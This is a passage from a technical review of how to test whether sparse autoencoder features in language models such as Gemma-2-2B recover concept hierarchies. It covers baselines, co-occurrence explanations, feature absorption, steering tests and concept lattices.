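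After the first version of the paper appeared in 2024, other interpretability researchers objected that the geometry shows up almost everywhere. They ran the same code on categories of emotions and found that words for joy looked perpendicular to sadness, much as the theory predicts for animals, although they thought opposites should point in opposite directions. They found the same pattern in five made-up categories of roughly a hundred random words each, and in real animal categories when they replaced Gemma's vectors with random ones.

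The critics attributed this to high dimension. Two random directions in $n$ dimensions have an average cosine of 0 with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.022 for Gemma's 2,048 dimensions. Whitening adds to the problem by pushing the word vectors further apart. If a model had at least as many dimensions as words, whitening could make all the word vectors exactly perpendicular, and the theorem's relations would then hold for any hierarchy, even a made-up one. The critics made a similar point about the paper's claim that categories such as mammal, bird and fish form the corners of a simplex (a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent), because a handful of random vectors in 2,048 dimensions will almost always do the same.

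The original team replied that the emotion plot was made without estimating a vector for joy. When they estimated it from the critics' own word lists, joy and sadness had a cosine of 0.22, which is small but about ten times the standard deviation for random directions. Their theory predicts a positive value because joy and sadness share a component for emotion. They agreed that the first version lacked baselines and added several.

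The baseline with random parents replaces each parent with a randomly chosen concept. The cosine then moves far from 0, and it is easy to see why. For two vectors of equal length with cosine $\rho$, the cosine between the parent and the difference is

$$-\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}},$$

which is −0.71 when the two are unrelated ($\rho = 0$). High dimension therefore predicts −0.71 for this test, not 0, and can't explain the main result by itself. It does remain a good explanation for some of the other relations in the paper, such as a parent being perpendicular to the difference between two of its children, because that cosine would be about 0 for unrelated vectors too.

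The baseline with shuffled words reassigns Gemma's vectors to words at random. The vector for "dog" might now belong to "diamond", but every word listed under *bird* is still listed under *animal*. This time the cosine stays close to 0. So the critics were right that meaningless concepts can pass the test, although the cause is set inclusion rather than high dimension. To see how it works, use simple averages in place of the paper's vectors, which are similar. Suppose the word vectors are all perpendicular with squared length $d$, and *animal* has $N$ words that include all the *bird* words. The average bird vector $\bar b$ and the average animal vector $\bar a$ satisfy

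$$\bar b \cdot \bar a = \frac{d}{N} = \bar a \cdot \bar a, \qquad \text{so} \qquad (\bar b - \bar a)\cdot \bar a = 0.$$

To break the set inclusion, Park and colleagues estimated each concept from a separate random 70% of its words. The cosine stayed near 0 for the real vectors and moved to about −0.2 for the shuffled ones. They conclude that the effect reflects meaning and not just set inclusion.

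This is real evidence, but it isn't conclusive, because the separate samples still overlap. About 70% of the sampled bird words also appear in the animal sample. For averages of perpendicular vectors with that much overlap, we would expect −0.16 if *animal* has four times as many words as *bird*, and −0.24 if it has twice as many. If the samples shared no words, the shuffled baseline would be −0.45 in the four-to-one case, making the comparison clearer.

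A more serious problem is that a made-up parent could pass the test. Suppose we pool equal numbers of words for birds, furniture and diseases, and call the result a concept. If the three averages $b$, $f$ and $s$ are perpendicular and have length one, the pooled average is $p = (b+f+s)/3$. Then $b \cdot p = 1/3$ and $p \cdot p = 1/3$, so $b - p$ is exactly perpendicular to $p$. Using separate words for parent and child wouldn't change this, because the averages describe whole categories rather than particular samples. Separate samples do rule out that the children are arbitrary lists of words, but they don't show that *animal* is a more natural parent for birds in the model than this mixture is.

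The similarity between siblings is better evidence on that point. Concepts with a common parent, such as *mammal* and *bird*, tended to have similar vectors in the real data but nearly perpendicular ones after shuffling. Parent and child vectors remained similar after shuffling because a child's members also belong to its parent. An arbitrary group such as *bird*, *furniture* and *disease* would presumably lack the similarity that real siblings have.

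The critics showed that perpendicular differences and simplices don't by themselves indicate a hierarchy. But Park and colleagues showed that Gemma's vectors for related words have structure that random directions and shuffled words don't reproduce. Whether that structure is specifically WordNet's is still open, and Nava and Wyart get the same near-zero cosines from word co-occurrence alone.

Later results are mixed. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) reports the same perpendicular pattern for WordNet pairs across the layers of models, not just at the output, and a cosine of about −0.30 between siblings after subtracting the parent. If the parent vector is close to the average of its children's, both findings are largely arithmetic, since deviations from an average sum to zero. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the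 conceptual structure* (2026) applied Park and colleagues' estimator to mathematical concepts in two reasoning models, using texts about each concept. The cosine was −0.67 to −0.68 for true parents and −0.70 for random ones, which is almost exactly what unrelated vectors give. This may be because texts about a general structure needn't include the texts about its special cases, so set inclusion doesn't help produce the perpendicular pattern.

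### A minimal set of controls

Someone reporting an agreement score for an SAE hierarchy should give these alongside it:

1. **Shuffled labels.** Use at least 1,000 shuffles, leave out the root, and report the average and the 95th percentile. Add a version that shuffles only among entries of similar depth and frequency.
2. **Replacement parents.** Report the share of links that survive when a random feature with a similar firing frequency replaces the parent.
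3. **Random subsets.** For each child entry, report the best F1 for a random subset of its parent of the same size, choosing the feature and threshold in the same way.
4. **An untrained network.** Train an SAE of the same width and sparsity on the same network with random weights, and run the whole comparison again. If possible, do it once more with the trained embeddings left in place.

Studies that compare vectors instead of extents should also estimate parent and child vectors from sets of words that don't overlap, and include made-up parents that combine unrelated categories.

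The first three baselines need no further training. Training an SAE on the untrained network takes about as long as training the original SAE, which took Korznikov and colleagues around 12 hours on a single GPU. People will be most tempted to skip this baseline, but it is the only one that can show whether the agreement depends on anything the network learned.

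## Why a high score does not show that the hierarchy is the model's own

If a recovered hierarchy matches WordNet much better than every baseline, the match is not luck and depends on something the network learned. But that may be only which words tend to appear together. The researcher's method could also have supplied the taxonomy, or the features could nest because of how they switch on and off. Even a hierarchy that exists in the activations may have little effect on what the model predicts.

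### Word statistics

Nava and Wyart trace the hierarchy in word vectors back to how often words appear near each other. They deleted every word from English Wikipedia that isn't a WordNet noun, counted pairs of words up to 16 places apart, and gave closer pairs more weight. Then they compared each count with chance:

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)}.$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is the share of all nearby pairs that consist of words $i$ and $j$, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are the two words' overall shares. $M_{ij}$ is zero if the words appear together as often as they would by chance, and positive if they appear together more often.

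Their assumption is that $M_{ij}$ depends only on how many steps separate the two words in WordNet, and that it is positive and shrinks with distance. On average this holds quite well, and the fitted curve is $f(d) = 1.967\,e^{-1.235d}$. For the organism tree it gives these values:

| Steps apart | Example | $f(d)$ | Co-occurrence relative to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *bird* and *animal* | 0.572 | 1.80 |
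| 2 | *bird* and *fish* | 0.166 | 1.18 |
| 3 | *bird* and *plant* | 0.048 | 1.05 |
| 4 | *bird* and *tree* | 0.014 | 1.01 |

These figures are averages for WordNet nouns at each distance, not counts for these particular words. Nava and Wyart also checked that close pairs don't score higher only because their common ancestor tends to be more specific. Among pairs whose lowest common ancestor is at the same depth, $M$ still falls with distance.

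Word2vec, an older method for learning word vectors, in effect fits vectors so that their inner products reproduce $M$. The main directions of variation among its vectors are therefore the leading eigenvectors of $M$. Nava and Wyart prove what these look like for a symmetric tree, and the small organism tree shows why. One contrast gives *bird* +1, *fish* −1 and every other word 0. Every other word is equally far from *bird* and *fish*, so their contributions to it cancel. This makes the contrast an eigenvector, with eigenvalue $f(0) - f(2) = 1.967 - 0.166 = 1.80$. The contrast between *tree* and *flower* has the same eigenvalue. The contrast between the whole animal branch and the whole plant branch has a larger one, 2.71, because the contributions of words within each branch add up. The only larger eigenvalue, 3.47, belongs to the direction in which all seven words have the same sign.

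So the leading directions split the tree from the top down. By the theorem, this happens for any positive, decreasing $f$ on a full tree with two children per entry, because the main split of a taller branch has an eigenvalue at least as large as that of a shorter one. Clustering the four bottom entries by these values of $f$ would rebuild the organism tree perfectly, using only information about which words appear near each other.

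Real counts are noisy, so Nava and Wyart tested the prediction on their sample of symmetric 15-word trees. They took the top $k$ directions from the theory and from the actual word vectors, and measured how far the two sets span the same space:

$$g(k) = \frac{1}{k}\,\|U_k^\top V_k\|_F^2.$$

The columns of $U_k$ and $V_k$ are the two sets of directions. The score is 1 when they span the same space and averages $k/15$ when the spaces are random. It has to compare whole spaces because directions with equal eigenvalues, such as the bird–fish and tree–flower contrasts, can be replaced by combinations of each other.

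Vectors built from the co-occurrence counts and Gemma 2B's output vectors both matched the theory substantially better than shuffled versions of the same vectors. This was true for trees under *organism*, for trees under *cognition*, and across the 21 WordNet entries with enough words below them to sample. The match was also better than a stricter baseline that shuffled vectors only within each 15-word tree.

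The evidence is weaker for the activations on which researchers usually train SAEs. At the middle layer of Gemma and of a small Llama model, the match was above the baselines but much lower than for the output vectors. Nava and Wyart gave each model only single nouns such as "Cat" and tried only one layer, so it remains unclear how far word statistics can explain the hierarchy in ordinary activations.

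The proof also covers word2vec rather than the training of a language model. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, narrow this gap a little by studying a simplified model in which training can freely adjust each word's and each context's vector. Learning to predict the next word produces vectors that reflect a table of which words can follow which contexts. For toy sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]", the table's largest component separates plants from animals, and the next separates mammals from other animals. They also argue that training learns the larger components first. A model that only learned to predict the next word could therefore pick up broad categories before narrow ones, without any pressure to represent kinds as such.

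A hierarchy learned from co-occurrence is arguably still a hierarchy in the model. If Gemma's vectors separate animals from plants and then birds from fish, an SAE that finds this structure has found something real, whatever its source. This is consistent with Nava and Wyart's conclusion that the organisation of word vectors "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it". They showed that word counts are sufficient to produce the geometry, but they didn't test what Gemma does with it, so the model may also rely on it.

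A researcher can test whether word co-occurrence alone could produce a high score by building word vectors from co-occurrence counts, recovering a hierarchy from them by the same method, and scoring it against the same reference taxonomy. If this hierarchy scores as well as the model's, the model's score is not evidence that it has learned more than co-occurrence. The most informative entries are those that co-occurrence counts and WordNet would group differently. For example, text probably mentions whales alongside fish more often than alongside mice, so placing a whale feature under a mammal feature would be better evidence than placing a sparrow feature under a bird feature.

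### Taxonomies that enter through the method

In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a dictionary to contain one feature for each of six preset relation types, such as university and city of birth. They first trained a version of GPT-2 on questions about made-up people and froze it. After training the dictionary in the usual way, they reserved one feature for each relation and added a loss that is lower when that feature fires on questions about its relation and the other five do not. Another term penalises correlations between these six features and the 10,000 ordinary ones.

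Yang and colleagues could make GPT-2 answer a question about a different relation by switching which relation's reserved feature was active, with a success rate of 94.8%. In an ordinary SAE, the most informative feature for each relation was no more informative than the second most informative. An agreement score would therefore be excellent for the dictionary with reserved features and poor for the ordinary one, even though the language model is frozen throughout. The swaps do show that GPT-2 has the information in a form that simple linear changes can act on. But Yang and colleagues caution that the one-to-one match between features and relations comes from their training objective and may not reflect how GPT-2 itself arranges the relations.

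Their list is flat, so it contains no hierarchy to score. If a similar loss used *animal*, *bird* and *fish* as its targets, agreement with WordNet on those entries would be as uninformative as *TaxoSAE*'s agreement with its own taxonomy. Researchers who use such a loss should exclude some branches of the taxonomy from it and compute agreement only on those branches.

Human categories can also enter the score through feature names, which is less obvious. Suppose a feature fires on owls, sparrows, kites and paper aeroplanes. If its strongest examples are mostly owls and sparrows, a language model will probably name it "birds". A check of that name against WordNet will then count a link from an animal feature as correct, although the feature is closer to "things that fly". The labeller has replaced an unfamiliar grouping with the nearest familiar one. The problem is worse if the labeller is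 given the child features when it names the parent, because it can then supply a suitable hypernym for "owls" and "sparrows" without using any evidence of what the parent fires on.

We don't know how much the labeller's own knowledge of the taxonomy inflates agreement scores, but an experiment by Zhang and colleagues gives a reason not to trust a language model's impression. They looked at pairs of features that often fire together and asked a model whether the inputs that activate both capture what the two features have in common. The model said yes for 38% of the pairs where a short rule described those shared inputs well on held-out data and 37% of the pairs where the rule didn't, so its answers gave no useful indication of fit. Naming features for a taxonomy is a different task, though, and the experiment didn't test the effect of the labeller's knowledge of the taxonomy.

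A more direct test would give the labeller artificial features, such as sets of inputs in which 60% are about birds and the rest are about something unrelated. If the labeller names these features "birds", its labels will agree with WordNet better than the features do.

### Nesting from the dictionary's gates

An SAE feature has a gate, which lets it fire only if its input passes some threshold or ranks high enough against the inputs of other features. Gates can make extents nest even when the data contain no hierarchy.

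Zhang and colleagues showed this with artificial two-dimensional data. They generated 12 partly overlapping clusters of 10,000 points, some near the centre and some further out, with no hierarchy among the cluster labels. They then trained many SAEs on the points. For each cluster, they identified the features that fire on all of its training examples, and then the region where all those features fire together. On average, the region for an inner cluster contained 92–95% of the neighbouring outer cluster, while the region for the outer cluster contained only 70–73% of the inner one. A linking rule with a threshold of 80% would therefore tend to make the inner cluster a parent of the outer one.

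The simplest kind of gate, a ReLU, suggests how this could happen. In two dimensions, a ReLU feature fires on everything to one side of a straight line. If it fires on the side away from the centre, a line that includes the inner cluster also includes the outer one, while a line further out can include only the outer one. Similarly, if a language model represents heat as a single direction, a feature with a low threshold could fire on both warm and boiling water, and one with a high threshold only on boiling water. The inputs that activate the second feature would then be a subset of those that activate the first, even though boiling isn't a kind of warm.

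Most nesting of this sort would contradict WordNet and lower the score, but it would raise the score if activations for general concepts lie nearer the centre than activations for specific ones. This is plausible, because an average of vectors that point in different directions is shorter than the vectors themselves, and the activation for "animal" may be something like an average over birds, fish and other animals. The gates would then put the bird feature under the animal feature because the animal activation is nearer the centre, and the result would match WordNet well.

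Some evidence from real models counts against this explanation. In Gemma-2-2B, Zhang and colleagues found that parent and child features have nearly perpendicular encoder directions, and they attribute the nesting to how the data are distributed. Their artificial example shows that gates can produce a hierarchy from flat labels, but not how often they do. One could test this for a particular type of dictionary by training one on artificial activations that have the same lengths and spread as the real ones but no nested groups, then counting the parent-child links.

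### Encoded but not used

A network encodes information if a simple method can read it off the activations, and uses that information if its output depends on it. A high agreement score shows at most that the model encodes the hierarchy, but someone who plans to steer the model by that hierarchy needs the model to use it.

Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, tested both. They worked with hierarchies of places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics, and kept only the facts that the language model already got right in a multiple-choice test. Their method, linear hierarchical encoding, starts from prompts such as "Tokyo is part of". Let $s$ be the activation for "Tokyo" at one layer and $o$ the activation for "Japan" at a later layer. The method approximates the model's own computation from one to the other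 by a linear map,

$$o \approx Ws + b,$$

and then runs the map backwards to find the direction in which places in Japan should lie.

Sakata and colleagues score these directions in two ways. Accuracy is the share of items whose activation has its largest inner product with the direction of the correct parent. For Causality, they take an item such as Paris, subtract the direction for France and add the direction for Germany. The edit succeeds if the model then gives Germany a higher probability than France. They fitted the maps on some branches and tested them on others, for example fitting on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and testing on Asia and Africa. These are the results for organisms:

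| Model | Accuracy | Causality |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.80 | 0.12 |

Both scores reflect more than chance. Across all five domains, shuffling the parent labels lowered Accuracy to below 0.02 in every model, and steering Llama 3.1 8B in random directions almost never succeeded. But Accuracy predicts Causality poorly. The two Qwen models have about the same Accuracy, yet steering succeeds about three times as often in the smaller one. Llama 3.1 8B has the lowest Accuracy of the four models and the second-highest Causality. For research topics, the parent could be recovered in 53–69% of cases, but steering succeeded in at most 19% in any model.

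The same gap appeared when Sakata and colleagues fitted a map on one domain and applied it to another. The map often still recovered parents, but steering with it became much less effective.

Qwen3 14B may still use the hierarchy despite low Causality, either through directions that this method misses or in a way that no linear edit can reproduce. But the result means that finding a hierarchy in the activations isn't enough to show that it controls anything.

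Even successful steering changes only one link in the hierarchy. If the model uses the hierarchy as a whole, moving Tokyo from Japan to France should also move it to Western Europe and Europe, while moving it to China should leave it in Eastern Asia and Asia. Sakata and colleagues tested this by editing only the direct parent and then asking the model about each level separately. The table gives success rates for places in Llama 3.1 8B. The first three columns cover edits that should change all three levels, and the last covers edits that should change only the country.

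| Source of the directions | New country | New region | New continent | Region stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear hierarchical encoding | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Linear classifier | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Average of the examples | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.87 |

The last column shows why a test needs both kinds of edit. Simple averaging is best at leaving the region unchanged, but only because its edits seldom change anything. Park and colleagues propose a steering test in which changing *bird* to *fish* should leave *animal* unchanged. An edit that does nothing would pass this test unless one also checks that *bird* changed to *fish*.

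Linear hierarchical encoding does much better when the higher levels should change. In one successful case, an edit that moved the city of Tiberias from Israel to Morocco also made the model rank Northern Africa above Western Asia, and Africa above Asia. On average, however, the continent changed about twice as often as the country. If all three averages cover the same places, then in at least a third of cases the model moved the place to the new continent without moving it to the new country. This doesn't fit the explanation that the model inferred the continent from the new country. More likely, the direction for France also contains a good deal of information about Europe, much as an absorbed bird feature also contains the animal direction. Sakata and colleagues say they haven't shown the model rewriting a whole tree, or passing a change up it step by step.

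Their directions come from labelled hierarchies, but the same tests would work on SAE features. A researcher could swap a bird feature for a fish feature and ask the model what the thing is at each level of the taxonomy. But if the bird feature has absorbed the animal direction and the fish feature hasn't, the swap also removes the information that the thing is an animal. The model would fail the test because of the dictionary, even if its own representation of birds and fish were perfectly hierarchical.

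## Why a low score does not show that the model lacks a hierarchy

Absorption can also lower an agreement score even when the model's hierarchy is intact. A poor match with WordNet has at least four possible causes, and only one of them concerns how the model organises concepts.

| Cause | How it shows | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The dictionary distorts the model's structure | Linear classifiers find the concepts in the activations but no feature does, or the links change with the dictionary's size and sparsity | Score several dictionaries trained on the same activations |
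| The matching step fails | The links change with the matching rule, or several features together fit a concept that no single feature fits | Rescore with a second rule |
| The reference is a poor standard | People accept many of the links that count as errors | Check a sample of errors by hand, and add labels that cut across the taxonomy |
| The model groups things differently | The mismatch survives the other checks and is much larger than for random subsets | Look for what the inputs of a misplaced feature have in common |

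The model may also simply lack the hierarchy, but a low score can't distinguish that from anything in the table.

### One model, several hierarchies

If the dictionary is at fault, different dictionaries for the same activations should give different hierarchies. Zhang and colleagues found this in Gemma-2-2B. For each letter of the alphabet, they chose parent features that track words starting with that letter. Any other feature counted as a child if at least half of its tokens started with the letter. These are averages over the letters for three Top-K dictionaries of about 65,000 features:

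| Active features per token | 40 | 160 | 640 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the parent fires when a child does | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Share of a letter's tokens on which only a child fires | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Number of letters for which the parent fires on at least half the tokens | 0.3 | 1.0 | 8.9 |

A linking rule with a threshold of 0.8 would miss many of the links at 40 active features and find most of them at 160. At 640 it would find nearly all of them, but the "parent" for one letter would also fire on most words starting with several other letters. The language model is the same in every column, so a researcher who had only the sparsest dictionary could wrongly conclude that Gemma's spelling features are flat.

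Top-K dictionaries allow a more direct check, because a feature can have a positive score and still not fire if enough others outrank it. Zhang and colleagues looked at tokens on which a child fired without its parent. With 20 active features, the parent's score was still positive on 85–96% of these tokens, compared with 2–12% for a random feature. So the parent usually responded to the token, but other features outranked it. Sometimes, though, the parent was far from firing. In dictionaries with 80 or more active features, its median rank on such tokens was between 500 and 2,900.

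Peng and colleagues explain lost parents by the number of features the dictionary has available for a family of concepts. Suppose a model has one direction for pets, one for dogs and one for cats. A dictionary with a single feature for the family will learn something close to the pet direction, and that feature will fire on every pet. With two features, the best solution is "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no feature fires on all pets even though both contain the pet direction. With three features, the parent can return. They saw this pattern in words starting with "a", taking the features of their largest dictionary as the true directions. In a dictionary of 2,048 features, the "ab" feature was roughly 0.85 times the "ab" direction plus 0.36 times the "a" direction. In the largest dictionary, a single "a" feature fired on 93–100% of the words with each of the four prefixes they list.

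This suggests that bigger dictionaries will solve the problem, but Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in wider dictionaries and doubted that tuning size or sparsity would be enough. Peng and colleagues raised the number of active features from 32 to 128 as their dictionaries grew, which makes the two results easier to reconcile. In Zhang and colleagues' widest Top-K dictionaries, absorption affected 22–32% of the tokens that a linear classifier got right at 20–40 active features. The rate was at most 2.4% in every Top-K dictionary with at least 160 active features, whatever its size. Sparsity therefore seems to matter more than width, although the last column of the table shows the effect of relaxing it too far. Peng and colleagues also used text-embedding models, so their results may not carry over to Gemma.

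Absorption can also be partial. Grandien and colleagues describe a soft form, in which the parent still fires but grows weaker as the child grows stronger. A researcher who sets a high firing threshold could then miss a link that would appear at a threshold of zero.

*TaxoSAE* comes close to a case where we know the model has the hierarchy, because it first fine-tuned GPT-2 on the hypernym facts it later looked for. It then tested a supervised dictionary on general concepts that the dictionary's training questions had never covered. The dictionary identified the hypernyms of these concepts with an accuracy 31.3 percentage points above the strongest baseline, and all the baselines used unsupervised features at the upper levels. So unsupervised features can be a poor way to read a hierarchy even when the model has learned it. We can't infer from this how much an ordinary model knows, since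 this one was trained on the answers.

### The concept lattice

To find out where a human concept belongs in a dictionary that has no feature for it, Zhang and colleagues use a structure called a concept lattice. It needs only a table of which features fire on which inputs. Here is a small made-up one:

| Input | Animal feature | Bird feature | Swimming feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owl | fires | fires | |
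| Penguin | fires | fires | fires |
| Trout | fires | | fires |
| Oak | | | |

Two operations go back and forth between inputs and features. For a set of inputs $A$, collect the features that fire on all of them. For a set of features $M$, collect the inputs on which they all fire. With $E_i$ as the extent of feature $i$,

$$\text{features}(A) = \{i : A \subseteq E_i\}, \qquad \text{inputs}(M) = \bigcap_{i \in M} E_i.$$

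If we start with the owl, the features that fire on it are animal and bird, and the inputs on which both fire are the owl and the penguin. We get back two inputs because this dictionary has no way to single out owls from other birds. If we start with the owl and the penguin, we get the same two back. A set of inputs that comes back unchanged, together with the features they share, is a node of the lattice.

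The example has five nodes. The top node contains all four inputs, which have no feature in common. Below it is the node for the three animals, and below that are two nodes, one for the owl and the penguin and one for the penguin and the trout. The lowest node contains only the penguin. Moving down the lattice always removes inputs and adds features, because the smaller set of inputs has more features in common.

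The penguin node sits below both the bird node and the swimming node, so the structure isn't a tree. The penguin node has no feature of its own, and exists only because the bird and swimming features fire together on penguins and on nothing else. The structure is a lattice because any two nodes have a most general node below both and a most specific node above both. For the bird and swimming nodes, these are the penguin node and the animal node.

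The exact version requires a feature to fire on every example of a concept, and most real features are too noisy to do that, so a broad concept often ends up at the top with no features. Zhang and colleagues instead count a feature as covering a concept if it fires on at least 70% of the concept's examples. Intersecting all the covering features still doesn't work well, because two features that each fire on 80% of the examples may fire together on only 60% of them. When they tried it on the 26 letters, the intersection lost more than 30% of the letter's tokens in 84% of cases for Top-K dictionaries and 99% for dictionaries with the simple sparsity penalty. They settled on a single feature per concept, the smallest one that covers it.

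### Mapping human concepts into Gemma-2-2B

The inputs were the 168,964 tokens in Gemma's vocabulary that contain only English letters, with or without a leading space. Each token followed two lines of examples in the style of Chanin and colleagues' spelling task, such as "tartan has the first letter: T". The activations came from layer 12 at the token's position. The 36 dictionaries covered two types (Top-K and the simple penalty), three sizes from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, and six levels of sparsity.

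Zhang and colleagues then defined 1,628 human concepts. Most are about spelling, including 319 two-letter prefixes and 1,101 three-letter ones. Sixteen are hand-written lists of English words, such as weekdays, months, colours and animals, and four are groups that pool several lists, such as "time". The procedure for matching a concept to a feature is short:

1. List the features that fire on at least 70% of the concept's training tokens.
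2. Choose the one that fires on the fewest training tokens overall.
3. If no feature qualifies, or the chosen one fires on more than half of all tokens, leave the concept without a match.

The 1,628 concepts contain 1,614 pairs in which one concept lies inside the other by definition, as "st" lies inside "s". Across 36 dictionaries, there are 58,104 such pairs. A pair is nested if the larger concept's feature fires in at least 70% of the places where the smaller concept's feature fires, but not the other way round. It is merged if both concepts get the same feature, and not nested if neither feature lies inside the other. The table includes two of Zhang and colleagues' random-subset controls.

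| Pair | Nested | Merged | Not nested | Larger concept has no match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 58,104 pairs | 0.8% | 39.4% | 29.3% | 30.1% |
| Prefix inside its first letter | 0.3% | 38.2% | 26.8% | 34.3% |
| Random subset of the letter | 0.1% | 64.1% | 1.4% | 34.3% |
| Word list inside its group (weekdays, time) | 12.4% | 20.7% | 59.8% | 6.6% |
| Random subset of the group | 0.8% | 79.0% | 13.4% | 6.6% |

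The remaining pairs, at most 0.5% in each row, are upside down, with the larger concept's feature inside the smaller one's.

In the first row, 29% of the pairs are real disagreements with the human hierarchy, or about 42% of those in which the larger concept had a match. An agreement score would reduce this row to a recall of 0.8%, which suggests that the dictionaries contradict the hierarchy almost everywhere. In 30% of the pairs, the larger concept had no match, so there was no link to test. In another 39%, the dictionary had no more specific feature for the smaller concept, so it used the larger one's. Random subsets were mostly merged in this way too, as one would expect for sets that have no feature of their own. Merging also follows the human categories to some extent, since two different letters got the same feature in only 0.3% of cases.

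The controls show that these disagreements are not just an accident of choosing small features. Only 1.4% of random subsets are not nested, against 27% of the prefixes. For word lists, the corresponding figures are 13% and 60%. But word lists also stay nested far more often than random subsets do (12% against 0.8%). Weekdays, for example, often have their own feature, and sometimes it sits inside the one for time. There are only 11 such pairs of a list and a group, tested repeatedly across 36 dictionaries, so a different choice of lists could change these figures a lot.

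Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting the shares of pairs that stay nested, merge or are not nested, along with a random control. The same breakdown would suit WordNet scores, because merged pairs call for a larger dictionary or groups of features, while for pairs that are not nested, researchers need to examine what the two features respond to.

### Why "tw" ends up under w

Words that start with "tw" also start with "t", so we'd expect their feature to lie inside the one for t, but it doesn't in the smallest Top-K dictionary with 40 active features. The feature matched to t fires on 10,347 training tokens, and the feature matched to w fires on 5,138. Both cover "tw", and the rule assigns "tw" to the w feature because no smaller feature covers it. Only 6% of the w feature's tokens also activate the t feature, below the required 70%, so the pair counts as not nested.

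The w feature covers "tw" because the dictionary's nearest match to the human concept "starts with w" is more like "w near the start". Only 52% of the feature's tokens start with w, while 83% contain a w somewhere. The other letters show the same pattern. Depending on the letter, the matched feature fires on 25–90% of tokens that have the letter in second place but not in first, and on only 3–27% of tokens that have it in neither. If the features are read as "letter near the start", "tw" belongs under both t and w. Prefixes lie inside the feature of their first letter 96% of the time and inside that of their second letter 44% of the time.

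This makes it hard to call the result an error in the dictionary. The t feature fires on "tw" words, so the dictionary contains the expected relation as well as a second, equally sensible one. The list of human concepts includes "the second letter is w", but the 58,104 pairs include no links from prefixes to their second letters. The reference gives "tw" only one parent, though two would be reasonable, much as a tree of mammals must place the weasel with either small animals or predators.

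Some cases are less meaningful because small numerical differences decide them. "Am" ends up under a feature for words that contain "m", which fires on 12,147 tokens, while the feature for "a" fires on 12,716. If the "m" feature had fired on 5% more tokens, "am" would have merged with "a" instead. One of the successes is just as sensitive. In a larger dictionary, "sw" has its own feature and counts as nested inside "s", but only 72% of that feature's tokens activate the "s" feature, so it would not have counted as nested with a threshold of 75%.

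### Absorption as overlap

Chanin and colleagues, who gave the usual account of absorption, assume that the general concept is present whenever the specific one is. For example, every form of the word "short" starts with S.

Zhang and colleagues found 7,067 absorbing features in 31 dictionaries, counting a feature as absorbing if it supplied the letter's direction in place of the parent features on at least three test tokens. In the lattice, none of them lay below the feature it displaced, and in 99.99% of cases neither feature lay inside the other.

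The usual account predicts much the same result, because full absorption leaves the two extents with no overlap. Better evidence against it is that about half of the absorbing features' tokens don't start with the letter. A feature for "short" could not produce that figure, because its tokens belong to the concept even when the parent feature doesn't fire on them.

One example comes from the same small dictionary as "tw". Its s feature misses 682 of the test tokens that start with s. Other features absorb 486 of those, including 306 absorbed by a single feature that fires on "st" anywhere in a token. Only 56% of the tokens it fires on start with s. These include "stasis" and "STOR", but it also fires on "RestController" and "isStatic". "S near the start" and "st anywhere" overlap, but neither is a special case of the other, and where they overlap, the more specific feature fires alone. Other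 absorbing features fire on a word and its translations, such as "love", "Liebe" and "amor", which aren't a special case of starting with l.

The distinction matters for using absorption to recover a hierarchy, which Chanin and colleagues suggest as future work. A link from s to "st anywhere" would be wrong for nearly half of the tokens under "st anywhere". One should first check that every token that activates the absorbing feature falls under the human concept, or is among the tokens that a linear classifier for that concept picks out.

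Absorption accounted for only 19% of the tokens that a letter's matched feature missed. Across the dictionaries, the overall miss rate correlated at only 0.15 with the absorption rate. The correlation was 0.95 when Zhang and colleagues counted only misses where another feature related to the letter fired instead. If no related feature fires, the dictionary may have no good feature for the concept, or the model may represent the concept weakly on those inputs.

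### Which cause fits the Gemma result?

Gemma clearly encodes first letters, since a linear classifier trained on the same activations was right 95.8% of the time. But when a letter's matched feature was broader than the letter, the classifier was typically right on 97% of the letter's tokens that the feature covered and only 36% of those it missed. Many of the missed tokens were foreign words, such as Indonesian verbs beginning with "ber". A better dictionary would probably not help much with these.

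The matching rule has a large effect. When Zhang and colleagues matched prefixes by F1 instead, they typically got a small feature that fired on just 15% of the prefix and, in 78–89% of cases, was unrelated to the letter's feature. Both rules fail to recover the spelling hierarchy, but in different ways, and F1 matches can't be used to tell which pairs have merged. Allowing only one feature per concept also hides some matches. No single feature in any dictionary had an F1 above 0.7 for "has a leading space and a capital letter", but the overlap of two features did in 36% of dictionaries.

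The concepts limit what we can conclude about meaning. Only 47 of the 1,628 involve word lists, and none of the links come from WordNet. Links between prefixes and letters, or between longer and shorter prefixes, make up 88% of the pairs. The model received each token after two spelling examples, not in a sentence, so even "Monday" appeared in a context where its first letter mattered more than its meaning. A feature for time might behave differently in ordinary text. All the results come from one layer of one model. The researchers set the 70% threshold by hand and checked only some alternatives.

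The Gemma result probably has several causes, and a different grouping inside the model is the hardest of them to establish from features alone.­

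## Scoring a hierarchy without a human reference

Scoring against a reference taxonomy gives a dictionary no credit for putting "tw" under *w* if the taxonomy lacks that link, even if the arrangement makes sense. The alternative is to judge a hierarchy by its internal consistency. Parent features should be more general than their children and should fire when their children do, and one can check both without human names for the features.

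### Seven scores

Grandien and colleagues set out seven requirements for a hierarchy of general and specific features, with a score for each. Three of the scores depend on what the features respond to. These three use the embedding $e(x)$, the vector that the model under study produces for an image $x$.

Monosemanticity measures whether a feature responds to one kind of thing. If $\tilde a_f(x)$ is the activation of feature $f$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, then

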